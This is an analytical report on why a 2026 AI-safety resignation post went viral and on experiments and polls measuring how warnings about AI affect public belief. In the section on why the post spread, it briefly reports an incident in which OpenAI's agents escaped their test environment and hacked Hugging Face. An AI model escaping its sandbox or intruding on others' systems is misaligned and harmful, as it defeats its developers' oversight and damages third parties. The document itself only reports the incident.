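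Suppose a warning is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and people decide in turn which it is. Each person's evidence points to the right answer 70% of the time. The first person follows their own evidence. The second also follows their own evidence if it agrees with the first person's choice, and otherwise tosses a coin.

| Evidence of the first two people | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
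| Both right | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | Both choose correctly |
| First right, second wrong | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 | Half the time both choose correctly, otherwise they split |
| First wrong, second right | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 | Half the time both choose wrongly, otherwise they split |
| Both wrong | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | Both choose wrongly |

The first two people both choose correctly with probability 0.49 + 0.105 = 0.595, and both choose wrongly with probability 0.09 + 0.105 = 0.195. In the remaining 21% of cases, they make different choices.

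If the first two people choose the same answer, the third should copy them even when the third person's own evidence points the other way. That evidence cancels out the first person's, but the second person's choice still favors the shared answer, because it was more likely to come from agreeing evidence than from a coin toss. The third person is then only 57% confident in that answer, but that is enough to choose it. The third person's choice reveals nothing new, so the fourth person faces the same calculation, as does everyone after that.

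If the first two people choose differently, their choices cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first. The chance that no cascade has begun after ten people is 0.21⁵, or about 1 in 2,400. In the long run, about 25% of cascades are wrong (0.195 / (0.595 + 0.195)). Someone acting alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so copying helps a little. But if eleven people revealed their evidence and took a majority vote, they would be wrong only about 8% of the time.

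An outsider who sees two people agree at the start should be about 75% confident that they are right, and no more confident after a million others have copied them. This casts doubt on Lichtenberg's remark that "the wisdom of crowds is speaking loudly" in the response to Coxon. Crowds are wise when their members judge independently, and 164,000 reposts may reflect very little independent judgement. Cascades are also fragile in the model, because everyone knows that they rest on little evidence, so a modest amount of new public information can reverse them.

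The model fits the post only in part. X users can read the arguments as well as the counts, and seeing a post isn't the same as choosing to endorse it. Hubinger, Marks and Benton also had their own knowledge of Anthropic, so they were not simply copying Coxon. But they work at the same company and have probably heard many of the same arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers would be. Lambert thinks many employees of the leading companies, especially Anthropic, are out of touch, and that working there distorts their forecasts.

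### Availability cascades

In 1999 Timur Kuran, an economist, and Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, described a different process, the availability cascade. It builds on the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. When someone voices a fear and others repeat it, the fear comes to mind more easily and seems more plausible, so more people repeat it, even without new evidence.

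According to Kuran and Sunstein, some people repeat a claim because they take other people's statements as evidence, and others because disagreeing would make them look callous or ignorant. Activists they called "availability entrepreneurs" deliberately try to set off such cascades. Their best-known example was Love Canal, a neighborhood in New York State built beside a chemical dump. They argued that alarm about it in the late 1970s went far beyond the scientific evidence of harm and led to an expensive federal law on cleaning up waste sites.

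Lichtenberg points out that a cascade can amplify a true warning as readily as a false one, so Coxon's reach makes him neither more nor less credible than Sharma or Geoffrey Hinton.

Coxon's posts were easy to repeat because they contained little that readers could check. The journalist Taylor Lorenz said he was "vagueposting and fomenting fear" without proof of specific negligence. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon had revealed nothing about either company that wasn't already public. Forlini, who quoted both, shared the complaint but thought the lack of detail might make it easier for other employees to speak, since they wouldn't feel they needed proof.

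That would be a case of reputation working in the other direction. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the response a "preference cascade", in which people who have hidden an opinion voice it once they see others do so. Such a cascade gives the public new information, because each person reveals a belief they already held. paddo attributes the post's whole reach to this process. But the July letter had already shown that many employees wanted a slower pace, and Hinton had warned of catastrophe since 2023. Hubinger added a number and an admission that his own employer lacked a plan.

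To distinguish an availability cascade from a reasonable response to evidence, researchers would need to know whether people who saw the warning ten times, with the same arguments and facts each time, found it more plausible than people who saw it once. View counts can't show this, and neither can polls taken before and after the post unless they record how often each person saw it.

### Why this post

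Commentators have attributed the post's reach to Coxon's position, his colleagues' support, a public already uneasy about AI, organised publicity and luck. Most of these factors were absent from the earlier resignations and present in September, so their effects are hard to separate.

| | Leike, May 2024 | Sharma, February 2026 | Coxon, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resigned from a leading AI company | Yes | Yes | Yes |
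| Said AI could kill everyone within years | No | No | Yes |
| Senior colleague backed the warning with odds of extinction | No | No | Yes |
| Majority of Americans opposed data centers | No | Opinion was turning | Yes |
| Followed OpenAI's Hugging Face incident | No | No | Yes |

Insider status alone can't explain the difference, since Leike and Sharma were both more senior than Coxon and worked directly on safety. Ramkumar thought it mattered that Coxon was leaving the industry and had nothing left to gain. Coxon also gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving two months before they would have vested, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. But the post already had over 115 million views when Axios reported this on 9 September, so giving up the shares can't account for most of its reach. An essay about AI can also spread without a resignation. X users widely shared *Something Big Is Happening*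 in February 2026, although Matt Shumer, the AI entrepreneur who wrote it, had not quit a job.

Hubinger posted early enough to affect most of the thread's growth, which fits the idea that his support mattered. paddo contrasts Hubinger's post with the silence that met earlier resignations, but this exaggerates the difference, since Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly agreed with Leike that the company had more to do. Hubinger may also have commented because the thread was already spreading, as colleagues would have had less reason to respond to a post that few people had seen.

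Lichtenberg gives most weight to anger over data centers. Three separate trackers found that American opinion turned against them in February and March 2026. Before Coxon posted, a Reuters/Ipsos survey found that 64% of respondents did not think building them rapidly was good, and 77% were worried about higher electricity rates. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first quarter of the year. People who already distrusted AI companies may have been more willing to share an insider's accusation against them. But electricity bills are a very different concern from human extinction, and Lichtenberg offers no evidence that the same people were involved in both.

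Forlini, Lambert and Ramkumar all point instead to the incident in which OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident is closer to Coxon's subject because it gave people a real example of AI systems doing something their makers had not intended, and it happened only months before his post. The July letter came after both this incident and the turn in opinion against data centers, so neither was enough to make a warning spread as far as Coxon's post did.

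Coxon's announcement was planned to some extent. According to paddo, critics found that the Wall Street Journal's story appeared 18 minutes before the thread, and that three accounts concerned with AI policy shared it within 15 minutes. Lambert suspects that Coxon asked advocacy groups, and perhaps politicians such as Sanders, in advance to amplify the posts. But the Sanders post that Lambert links to came about 15 hours after Coxon's, by which time Sanders could have seen the news on his own.

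The online publication Pirate Wires made a stronger accusation in a post that SmokingJoe (2026) copied to the forum Free Republic as *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*. Pirate Wires cited unnamed sources who said that DEY., a public relations firm with prominent AI safety clients, was booking Coxon's interviews, although he had denied working with third parties. If true, that would help explain his television appearances. It would explain much less of the first night on X, because publicists routinely arrange interviews but rarely get 100 million views in a day. Lambert, who believes there was some coordination, also thinks nobody involved expected the post on X to spread so widely.

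Luck could have played a large part, because sharing multiplies small differences. Suppose each view of a post leads to R further views on average, through reposts and recommendations. If R is below 1, the total number of views is the starting number divided by (1 − R). With R at 0.9, a post ends up with 10 times its starting views. To get 28 times as many views from the same start, R would have to be about 0.996, an increase of only 11%. On a real platform R changes from hour to hour, but a 28-fold gap in views can still come from a much smaller difference in R. A slightly blunter message, a supportive colleague or a few large accounts that happened to be online could each have been enough.

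Coxon's post had one repost for every 1,030 views and Sharma's had one for every 200, so Coxon's viewers don't appear to have been more willing to share. Coxon's rate may be lower because a post's first viewers are mostly followers, who share more readily than strangers do. A fair comparison would use the number of reposts Coxon's thread had when it reached a million views.

### Data that would separate the explanations

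X could settle part of the question with records it already holds. Minute-by-minute view counts for Coxon's post, split into views from his followers, reposts and recommendations, would show whether growth sped up when Hubinger posted or was already rapid. If views were doubling every ten minutes before then and continued at the same rate, his support probably didn't matter much in the first hours. The same records would show how much the ranking software contributed.

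If data centers explain why the thread spread, sharing should have been heaviest where people were fighting local projects, and many of those who shared it should have posted about electricity prices or data centers before. If the Hugging Face incident mattered more, their earlier posts should mention the incident instead. Researchers could test both explanations by comparing a large sample of accounts that reposted the thread with a matched sample of accounts that saw it but didn't repost it.

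As with hit videos, comparing the famous cases with obscure ones would also help. A list of every public resignation over AI safety since 2023 might include some researchers whose colleagues backed them but whose posts still didn't spread widely.

An experiment could test whether the colleagues' support led more people to share Coxon's thread. Researchers would show people the thread on a mock feed, add Hubinger's post for a randomly chosen half, and count how many in each group shared the thread. They could vary the extinction claim in the same way, or first show some people a story about data centers. To measure the role of chance, they would run many separate copies of the feed, each with its own users, and see how much the thread's reach varied between them.

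## What experiments show about exposure and belief

People who have just read a warning about AI usually rate catastrophe as somewhat more likely than they did before, or than people who read no warning. In the largest randomised experiments, the rise was at most 7% of the answer scale. Studies without a comparison group have found changes that look bigger, but their designs probably account for some of the difference. None of the randomised experiments used a film like those on AI in Context or Species, so we can only infer such films' effects on beliefs from tests of headlines, articles and short written arguments.

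### Headlines about catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three preregistered experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. All were in the United States except 1,500 British participants in the second experiment. They were randomly assigned to see five headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, five about its present harms, five about its benefits, or none. Each headline came with a short opening text. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups would differ in subject rather than style.

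Compared with seeing no headlines, seeing the catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. These increases were 7% and 6% of the distance from the bottom of the scale to the top. On a ten-point scale, also used in the third experiment, the increase was 0.31 points, or 3%. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and three or four would pass the usual 5% test by chance even if none of the effects existed. After they corrected for this, the five-point results were still significant but the ten-point result was not.

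Hoes and Gilardi described the change as increased concern, but participants had rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each harm, not how worried they were. The researchers came to suspect that this question mixed likelihood with impact, and they asked about the two separately in the later experiments. Because the comparison group saw no headlines, some of the shift could also have come from having just thought about AI, whatever the headlines said.

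### The distraction hypothesis

Critics of AI risk content argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, and that this suits technology companies. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna have made this argument in print. Hoes and Gilardi call the idea the distraction hypothesis. If it is right, people who see headlines about catastrophe should rate present harms lower than people who see no headlines. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed those ratings. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests.

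| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
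| Impact if they occur | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occur | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only the fall in perceived impact in the second experiment supports the hypothesis, and it narrowly missed significance. The fall did not recur in the third experiment, which had more participants and asked each of them to rate every statement instead of one chosen at random. The third experiment's estimate and unadjusted p-value of 0.45 imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4 points, so a large loss of concern about present harms is unlikely, at least immediately after reading headlines.

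Ratings can miss distraction, because a person can rate both catastrophic and immediate harms 8 out of 10 even though they can't give both their full attention. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants in the earlier experiments to rank the risks. Bias, misinformation and job losses remained people's top concerns even after they saw the catastrophe headlines.

The distraction hypothesis may still be true of institutions. A government office with ten staff and a fixed budget has to choose which problems to work on, whatever concerns its staff would report in a survey. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, contrasts the experiments with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. It concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but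 leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes drew a similarly limited conclusion in a University of Zurich statement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

### Articles and arguments

A full article can change attitudes toward AI more than a few headlines do. In an experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025, about 3,000 Americans read a short definition of AI. Some then read a mock news article of about 400 words on either its benefits or its risks. Compared with the definition alone, the article on risks lowered ratings of AI's effects on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, while the article on benefits raised them by only 0.40. Readers of the article on risks also agreed more strongly, by 0.31 points, that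 scientists should understand all the possible problems before releasing more AI.

That article was about errors, surveillance and unfeeling robots, and the survey then asked about the same areas of life, so some readers may have repeated what they had just read. The groups were also uneven, with 1,330 people in the comparison group but 829 and 877 in the other two. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, a rule that could not remove anyone from the comparison group. If they had assigned people evenly, they lost over a third of the article readers, and those who remained were probably more careful than the people in the comparison group.

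Reading a single sentence has a much smaller effect. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, an earlier experiment, found that 58% of people who read no message supported developing AI, compared with 59% of those who read a hopeful sentence and 55% of those who read that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Pictures of menacing robots from films made no difference.

Specific arguments for existential risk have also had small effects. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls in which participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, and estimated it again. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average estimate rose about 1.3 percentage points, from roughly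 24%. If the people who changed their estimates were equally likely to raise or lower them, a split at least as uneven as the one observed, 100 people to 75, would happen about 7% of the time.

One of the eleven arguments was a placebo, which was only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. Like the others, it was presented as an argument that AI might threaten humanity. It was third worst at raising people's estimates of that risk, but they rated it the third most compelling. Viewers who call an AI risk video convincing may therefore not have changed their minds. Only about 45 people read each argument, too few for a reliable ranking.

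In the first poll, each argument had counterarguments listed below it, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. After AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, more people raised their estimates than lowered them. A film that presents critics' views fairly, as 80,000 Hours tried to do in its third film, might persuade fewer people for the same reason, though a film can also answer objections, which the poll did not do.

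The argument that experts put a substantial chance, such as 5%, on human extinction did worst. One reader of the results suggested that people who had started with higher estimates lowered them toward 5%. If so, Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% could have reassured some people who saw it after Jacob Coxon's resignation.

### Readers who already know the subject

AI experts barely changed their views in a similar test. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, randomly gave AI researchers and engineers one of four readings. One was a vivid near-term scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and another was a WIRED article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading. Agreement that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks rose slightly, but no shift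 was significant, and the two readings produced similar responses. Only 87 people, about 22 per text, got past the reading, so the experiment could have detected only a large difference. About 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed took part, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

Some of the experts' written objections resemble criticism of the *AI 2027* film. One complained that the reading extrapolated "naively from a graph", and another saw "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". But the experts could also have been defending firm views they already held.

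Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested longer warnings on ordinary readers by analysing answers from 97 Americans before and after they read excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and other major harms. They used Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are if there was an effect than if there was none. The factor was about 147,000 for a more negative view of AI's impact on society and 37 for lower confidence in safety testing. The evidence was inconclusive on whether reading the excerpts changed the belief that humans could lose control of AI, which is the belief closest to the message of most AI risk content.

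The questions about control and safety testing were worded differently before and after participants read the warnings, so the new wording could explain a change in answers. Other groups answered the same surveys but read neutral articles in between. Comparing changes across the groups would have dealt with this problem, but the reported test used only the 97 people who read the warnings. The study's main result, from the 718 people in the other groups, was that describing AI systems as if they think and make decisions had little or no effect on opinions, compared with describing them in mechanical terms. This suggests that the content of a warning matters more than whether AI is described as a person.

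### Before-and-after studies

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise public awareness of existential risk, ran the best-known early tests of real news coverage. In December 2022 it surveyed 500 people in the United States and the Netherlands, in ten groups of 50. Each group answered questions, read an article or watched a video about the danger of AI, and then answered them again. Participants' mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Participants also listed the three events they thought most likely to cause extinction. On average, 40% ranked AI higher or added it to their list the second time. Videos increased awareness more than articles did.

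In April 2023 the Observatory repeated the test with 350 Americans and seven news items, and added a question about concern. Participants' likelihood estimates and their concern did not always rise together.

| News item | Rise in mean estimated chance of extinction, in percentage points | Rise in mean concern, on a 0–10 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Time, by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 11 | 1.3 |
| CNBC | 9 | 1.3 |
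| CNN | 9 | 1.5 |
| The Economist | 8 | 1.5 |
| Fox News video | 8 | 0.7 |
| Fox News article | 4 | 0.9 |
| Time, by Barten and Yampolskiy | 4 | 1.3 |

The Fox News video raised the estimated chance of extinction twice as much as the second Time article did, but raised concern only about half as much. With 50 people per item, this could be luck. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 15 points, each figure in the middle column would have a margin of error of about 4 points.

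The Observatory suggested that trusted outlets persuade people more. Over 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN or Time, compared with 55% to 62% for Fox News. But the seven items also differed in length, content and speakers. Researchers could isolate the effect of trust by showing the same article under different logos.

A public event at Harvard in March 2026 appears to have had a larger effect. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, then discussed it with the moderator, Greg Kestin, and took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports anonymous answers from 89 people, about half the audience, who completed surveys before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment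 rose from 50% to 70%.

The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. People had chosen from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares coded each range by its midpoint, so the median jumped 20 points when the middle person's answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Most people (54) did not change their answer, while 29 chose a higher range and 6 chose a lower one.

People who knew less about the subject changed their estimates more. Among the 15 who had previously heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates, none lowered them and the average rise was 12 points. The average rise was 10 points for those with moderate knowledge and 3 points for those who had heard a great deal. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers' estimates did not rise more just because they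 started lower. The newcomers may have heard more arguments that were new to them, while the experts may have given more weight to the counterarguments Kestin raised.

### How these designs inflate results

Participants who estimate the chance of extinction before and after watching a video about it can easily guess which way their answer is expected to move. Some will raise their estimate to be helpful or to show that they paid attention. This demand effect is hard to separate from persuasion without a comparison group. At Harvard, some people may also have felt social pressure to agree with the speaker they had just heard, although their answers were anonymous.

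Suppose viewers of an AI film raise their average estimate from 14% to 20%. Similar people who watch a film about volcanoes go from 14% to 17%, because the first survey got them thinking about AI. The AI film's own effect is then 3 points, half the 6-point rise among its viewers. This comparison would still leave some of the demand effect (people giving the answers they think researchers want), since viewers don't expect a volcano film to change their views on AI. AI Impacts' argument about music production is a better placebo in that respect, because people could tell which way it was meant to push them but it gave them no reason to change their estimates.

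Another problem with the Observatory's measure of awareness is that it counts people who moved AI up their lists without subtracting those who moved it down. That method would have shown an effect on 20% of participants in AI Impacts' main poll and omitted the 15% who moved the other way.

The Harvard result is hard to apply to other people because those who attend an evening talk about human extinction are probably more open to the argument than most. Their median estimate before the talk was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The Harvard respondents were also told to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded, which probably raised their estimates both before and after the talk. Another 40 people completed only the first survey. If some of them left because the talk didn't convince them, the results from those who stayed overstate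 its effect.

The average rise was 6.8 points in the Observatory's first study and 6.4 at Harvard, about five times the 1.3 points in AI Impacts' poll. Study design can't explain all of this difference, because an hour-long event or a full article contains much more than a short argument. Small samples add to the uncertainty. The required sample size can be estimated with the same approximation as for the thumbnail test, replacing p(1 − p) with the variance of people's answers. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a 6.8-point difference between two groups takes about 220 people in each group, while detecting a 1.3-point difference takes about 5,900 in each.

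### Video against text

In *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) tested whether video persuades better than text, using 72 clips and 7,609 Americans. One experiment used political advertisements, and the other used widely viewed YouTube clips about COVID-19. For each message, the researchers randomly assigned people to watch the clip, read a detailed transcript or receive nothing. Because the transcript included the words and described the important visuals, this comparison isolates the effect of the medium much better than the Observatory's did.

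Video was better than text at convincing people that an event had happened, such as a politician making a particular statement, by 0.26 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.28 in the second. Its advantage in changing attitudes was much smaller, at 0.08 and 0.11. An advantage of 0.08 would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 53rd. If this applies to AI, a film of Geoffrey Hinton predicting catastrophe would do more to convince viewers that he made the prediction than that it is correct.

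Reading the transcript changed attitudes by 0.07 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.14 in the second, compared with getting no message. Adding video's advantage over the transcript gives effects of about 0.15 and 0.25 for the clips. Wittenberg and colleagues suggested that they may have overstated the advantage of video, because a good article would probably be more persuasive than a transcript.

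*Let's Get Reel* (2026), a newer experiment on foreign policy, also found that video was not especially persuasive. An AI-generated video shifted policy preferences about as much as a long text and slightly less than a text with pictures. All three outperformed a short text on almost every measure. One-sentence warnings about AI also performed poorly, so the amount of detail may matter more than the medium. Professional films with a charismatic host might have a different effect.

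The Observatory found larger gains in awareness from videos than from articles, but its videos and articles were different news items. In the follow-up, the Fox News video raised estimated likelihood more than the Fox News article did, but raised concern slightly less.

Video may still be a good choice for a campaigner. In the experiments, people in the text group had agreed to read the text, but someone scrolling through a phone may stop for a film and ignore an article. If a film and an article are equally persuasive to people who finish them, but ten times as many people finish the film, the film changes ten times as many minds. Video's main advantage may therefore be that it gets and holds attention, which these experiments were not designed to measure.

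### How long the change lasts

None of the studies of AI warnings surveyed participants again weeks later, so nobody knows how much of the change lasts. The Observatory noted that in earlier research on other subjects, about half of such effects persisted. At that rate, the 6.8-point rise it measured would shrink to about 3.4 points. If half of the original rise also came from participants giving the answers they thought researchers wanted, the lasting change would be about 1.7 points.

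Wittenberg and colleagues cite political research in which newspaper opinion articles had sizable and lasting effects on policy views, while political advertisements had small, brief effects. They point out that advertisements usually concern candidates, about whom people already have firm opinions. AI risk is probably more like an unfamiliar policy issue, which would make a longer effect more likely. But many viewers see a warning once, between videos on other subjects, and may never think about it again.

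Repeated exposure could matter more than any single message. Hou and colleagues made this point about the language used to describe AI, whose effects might add up even if they are too small to detect in one session. A viewer who subscribes to a channel after one film will probably see more warnings. A study that showed people one warning and questioned them a month later would miss those later warnings unless it also recorded what people had watched in between.

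### Forced and chosen viewing

Survey participants are more attentive than most of a warning's real audience. Hou and colleagues paid people $16.50 to read seven or eight pages, and excluded anyone who got more than two of nine comprehension questions wrong. On YouTube, a typical view of the *AI 2027* film lasted 29% of its length. An experiment like Hou's therefore measures the effect a message can have when people take in all of it, which most real viewers won't do.

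Experiments also measure the effect on different people, because they assign a warning to everyone in a group, including those who would have scrolled past it. Suppose 5% of people would click on a film about extinction, and that it would raise their estimates by 2 points, because they already know much of the argument, and everyone else's by 7 points. An experiment that showed the film to all of them would find an average rise of 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 7 = 6.75 points, more than three times the effect on the people who would choose to watch it.

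The bias could also be in the opposite direction if the people who click are the most curious and open to persuasion. The Harvard results make the first possibility more plausible, because the people who knew most about the subject changed least. Recommender systems may add to the problem by showing new warnings mostly to people who have watched earlier ones, though a film that reached newcomers would avoid much of the difference.

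Researchers can measure both effects in one experiment. They would first ask everyone which of several films they would choose, then randomly let some people watch their choice and assign the rest a film. Among those assigned a film, the researchers could compare viewers of the AI film with viewers of another film, separately for people who had wanted to watch the AI film and people who had not. The effect on those who had wanted to watch it would be the best guide to how the film affects YouTube viewers.

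### Expected timing

None of these studies measured whether a warning changes when people expect a catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi came close by asking how likely harms were within ten years, but a higher answer could mean that a person now expects catastrophe sooner or thinks it more likely at any date. The Observatory asked about the next century, and Kestin and Soares set no time limit.

Before the readings, 42% of the experts in Field's study agreed that human-level AI was "too far away to be worth worrying about". The readings did not significantly change the answers to this question, which combines an expected date with a judgement about priorities. Hou and colleagues asked whether AI would match human doctors and teachers in 10 to 20 years. Their warnings, which included the phrase "With the clock ticking", had little or no effect on a combined score that included these questions.

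In a 2023 experiment, people perceived more risk from AI when they read that its effects would come soon than when they read that they were further off. This suggests that a closer date can make a warning more alarming, but it doesn't show that people come to believe the date.

*When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) reports a survey of when the Swedish public expects several AI developments, including superintelligence beyond human control. People who said they knew more about AI tended to expect uncontrollable superintelligence slightly later. Respondents saw no warning about AI, and it remains unclear how well informed or stable their guesses are. Researchers testing whether a warning changes these guesses would also need to question a comparison group twice, to measure how much the answers change without a warning.

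## Whether public opinion moved as online attention grew

The share of Americans concerned that AI would end the human race was 46% in April 2023, before films about AI risk had audiences in the millions, and 45% in spring 2026. It fell and recovered in between, and most of the recovery came before the best-known videos. Concern may have risen again in September 2026, around the time of Jacob Coxon's resignation post, but polls from that month can't show how much of any increase the post caused.

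### One question since 2023

Most surveys about AI cover a single point in time, so comparable data over several years are rare, according to Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* Some of the best come from the polling company YouGov, which has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will bring about "the end of the human race on Earth". The table combines those who answered "very" and "somewhat" concerned.

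| Interviews | Concerned |
|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 43% |
| 31 March to 2 April 2026 | 45% |

The first wave, from YouGov (2023), had 20,810 respondents, and YouGov (2023) had 1,989 that November. The late-2024 figure is from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* and probably belongs to the same series, since the question was worded almost identically. The two 2025 figures are from YouGov (2025) and the last is from YouGov (2026).

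The latest waves had about 1,100 respondents each and margins of error of about 4 points, so a change between two of them has to exceed about 5 points to be distinguishable from sampling error. The rise from March to June 2025 is just large enough, but the 2-point rise since then is not. The June 2025 interviews came before the first AI in Context film and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so neither can explain the recovery. Both later reached large audiences, but there was no clear further rise by the following April.

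The 2023 figure may have been unusually high because YouGov asked the question shortly after the open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Concern then dropped by about 10 points as news coverage shifted to other topics. If that pattern holds, a surge of attention can raise concern without changing its long-run level.

The national total may have been higher by September 2026. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. The headline comparison has no overall figure, but if liberals are a quarter of adults and nobody else changed, their 19-point rise would add nearly 5 points to the national total. Without exact interview dates, it is unclear whether liberals changed their minds before or after Coxon posted on 8 September.

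### Broader worries about AI

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. The share who are more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in early August 2023. It has since stayed between 50% and 52%, including in June 2026, according to *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026). The increase came when ChatGPT was new and extinction warnings first became world news, about two years before the big films. The figure was 37% in 2021, but the question was worded differently then (Pew Research Center, 2026).

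The share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI stayed flat overall between 2023 and 2026, but it rose from 42% to 55% among those under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

Other repeated survey questions show a later rise in concern. The share of Americans who told Bentley University and Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026.

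Those increases overlap with the growth of AI risk content, but there were no survey waves in between to show when in the year opinion changed. YouGov asked more often about AI's effects on society. The share expecting negative effects rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025 and 47% in June 2025. It was still 46% in April 2026, so the whole rise in this series came by June 2025.

The best evidence on the first half of 2026 comes from a panel survey, which questions the same people more than once. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports answers from 1,241 Americans surveyed in both February–March and June–July. A panel measures change more precisely than two separate samples, because the second sample might happen to include more worried people. Between the two waves, the AI documentary reached cinemas and Bernie Sanders held his panel discussion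 on superintelligence at the Capitol. The share of respondents who expected AI's impact on the United States to be negative changed by −1.4 points (95% confidence interval −5.1 to +2.3).

In the first survey wave, 78% of all respondents said they had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, and in the second 76% did. By this rough measure of exposure, the general audience for AI news did not grow, though the audience for warnings may have.

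### Polls after the resignation post

In Quinnipiac's September 2026 release, also titled *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. There is no comparable figure from March. The 80% who said they were concerned that month were answering a different question, about AI in general, so the lower September figure doesn't show that concern fell.

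Both polls included a question about whether AI would do more harm or good in respondents' day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm was 55% in March and 53% in September, while the share expecting more good stayed at 34%. The events of September had no visible effect on this measure. It may be the wrong measure for a warning about extinction, though, since someone can fear a catastrophe and still find a chatbot useful at work.

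The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a poll of 2,064 adults that the company Public First conducted for Politico on 13–15 September. Asked about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 17% called it almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate. These add up to 63%, but without the people who chose "moderate" the figure would be 37%, short of a majority. A CBS News poll published that week found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), they wanted to slow development but not stop it.

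Two YouGov headlines are the best sign that opinion was moving that month. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported on interviews from 18–21 September, and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of warnings. Neither shows that the warnings caused the change. A poll can correctly describe people as increasingly worried even if most of the increase happened months earlier.

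### How wording changes the result

Quinnipiac's 73% is 28 points above YouGov's 45% from April, but part of that gap comes from people who weren't sure, not from events over the summer. YouGov offered "not sure" as an answer and 18% chose it, whereas only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. Excluding these people raises YouGov's figure to about 54% and Quinnipiac's to about 74%, which reduces the gap to 20 points.

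The questions also describe different dangers, and it is easier to agree that AI "could potentially threaten" human survival than to worry that it will end the human race. Quinnipiac's March poll used live telephone interviewers, while YouGov's respondents answer online, and people may answer differently when speaking to an interviewer. These differences make it hard to isolate any effect of events between April and September.

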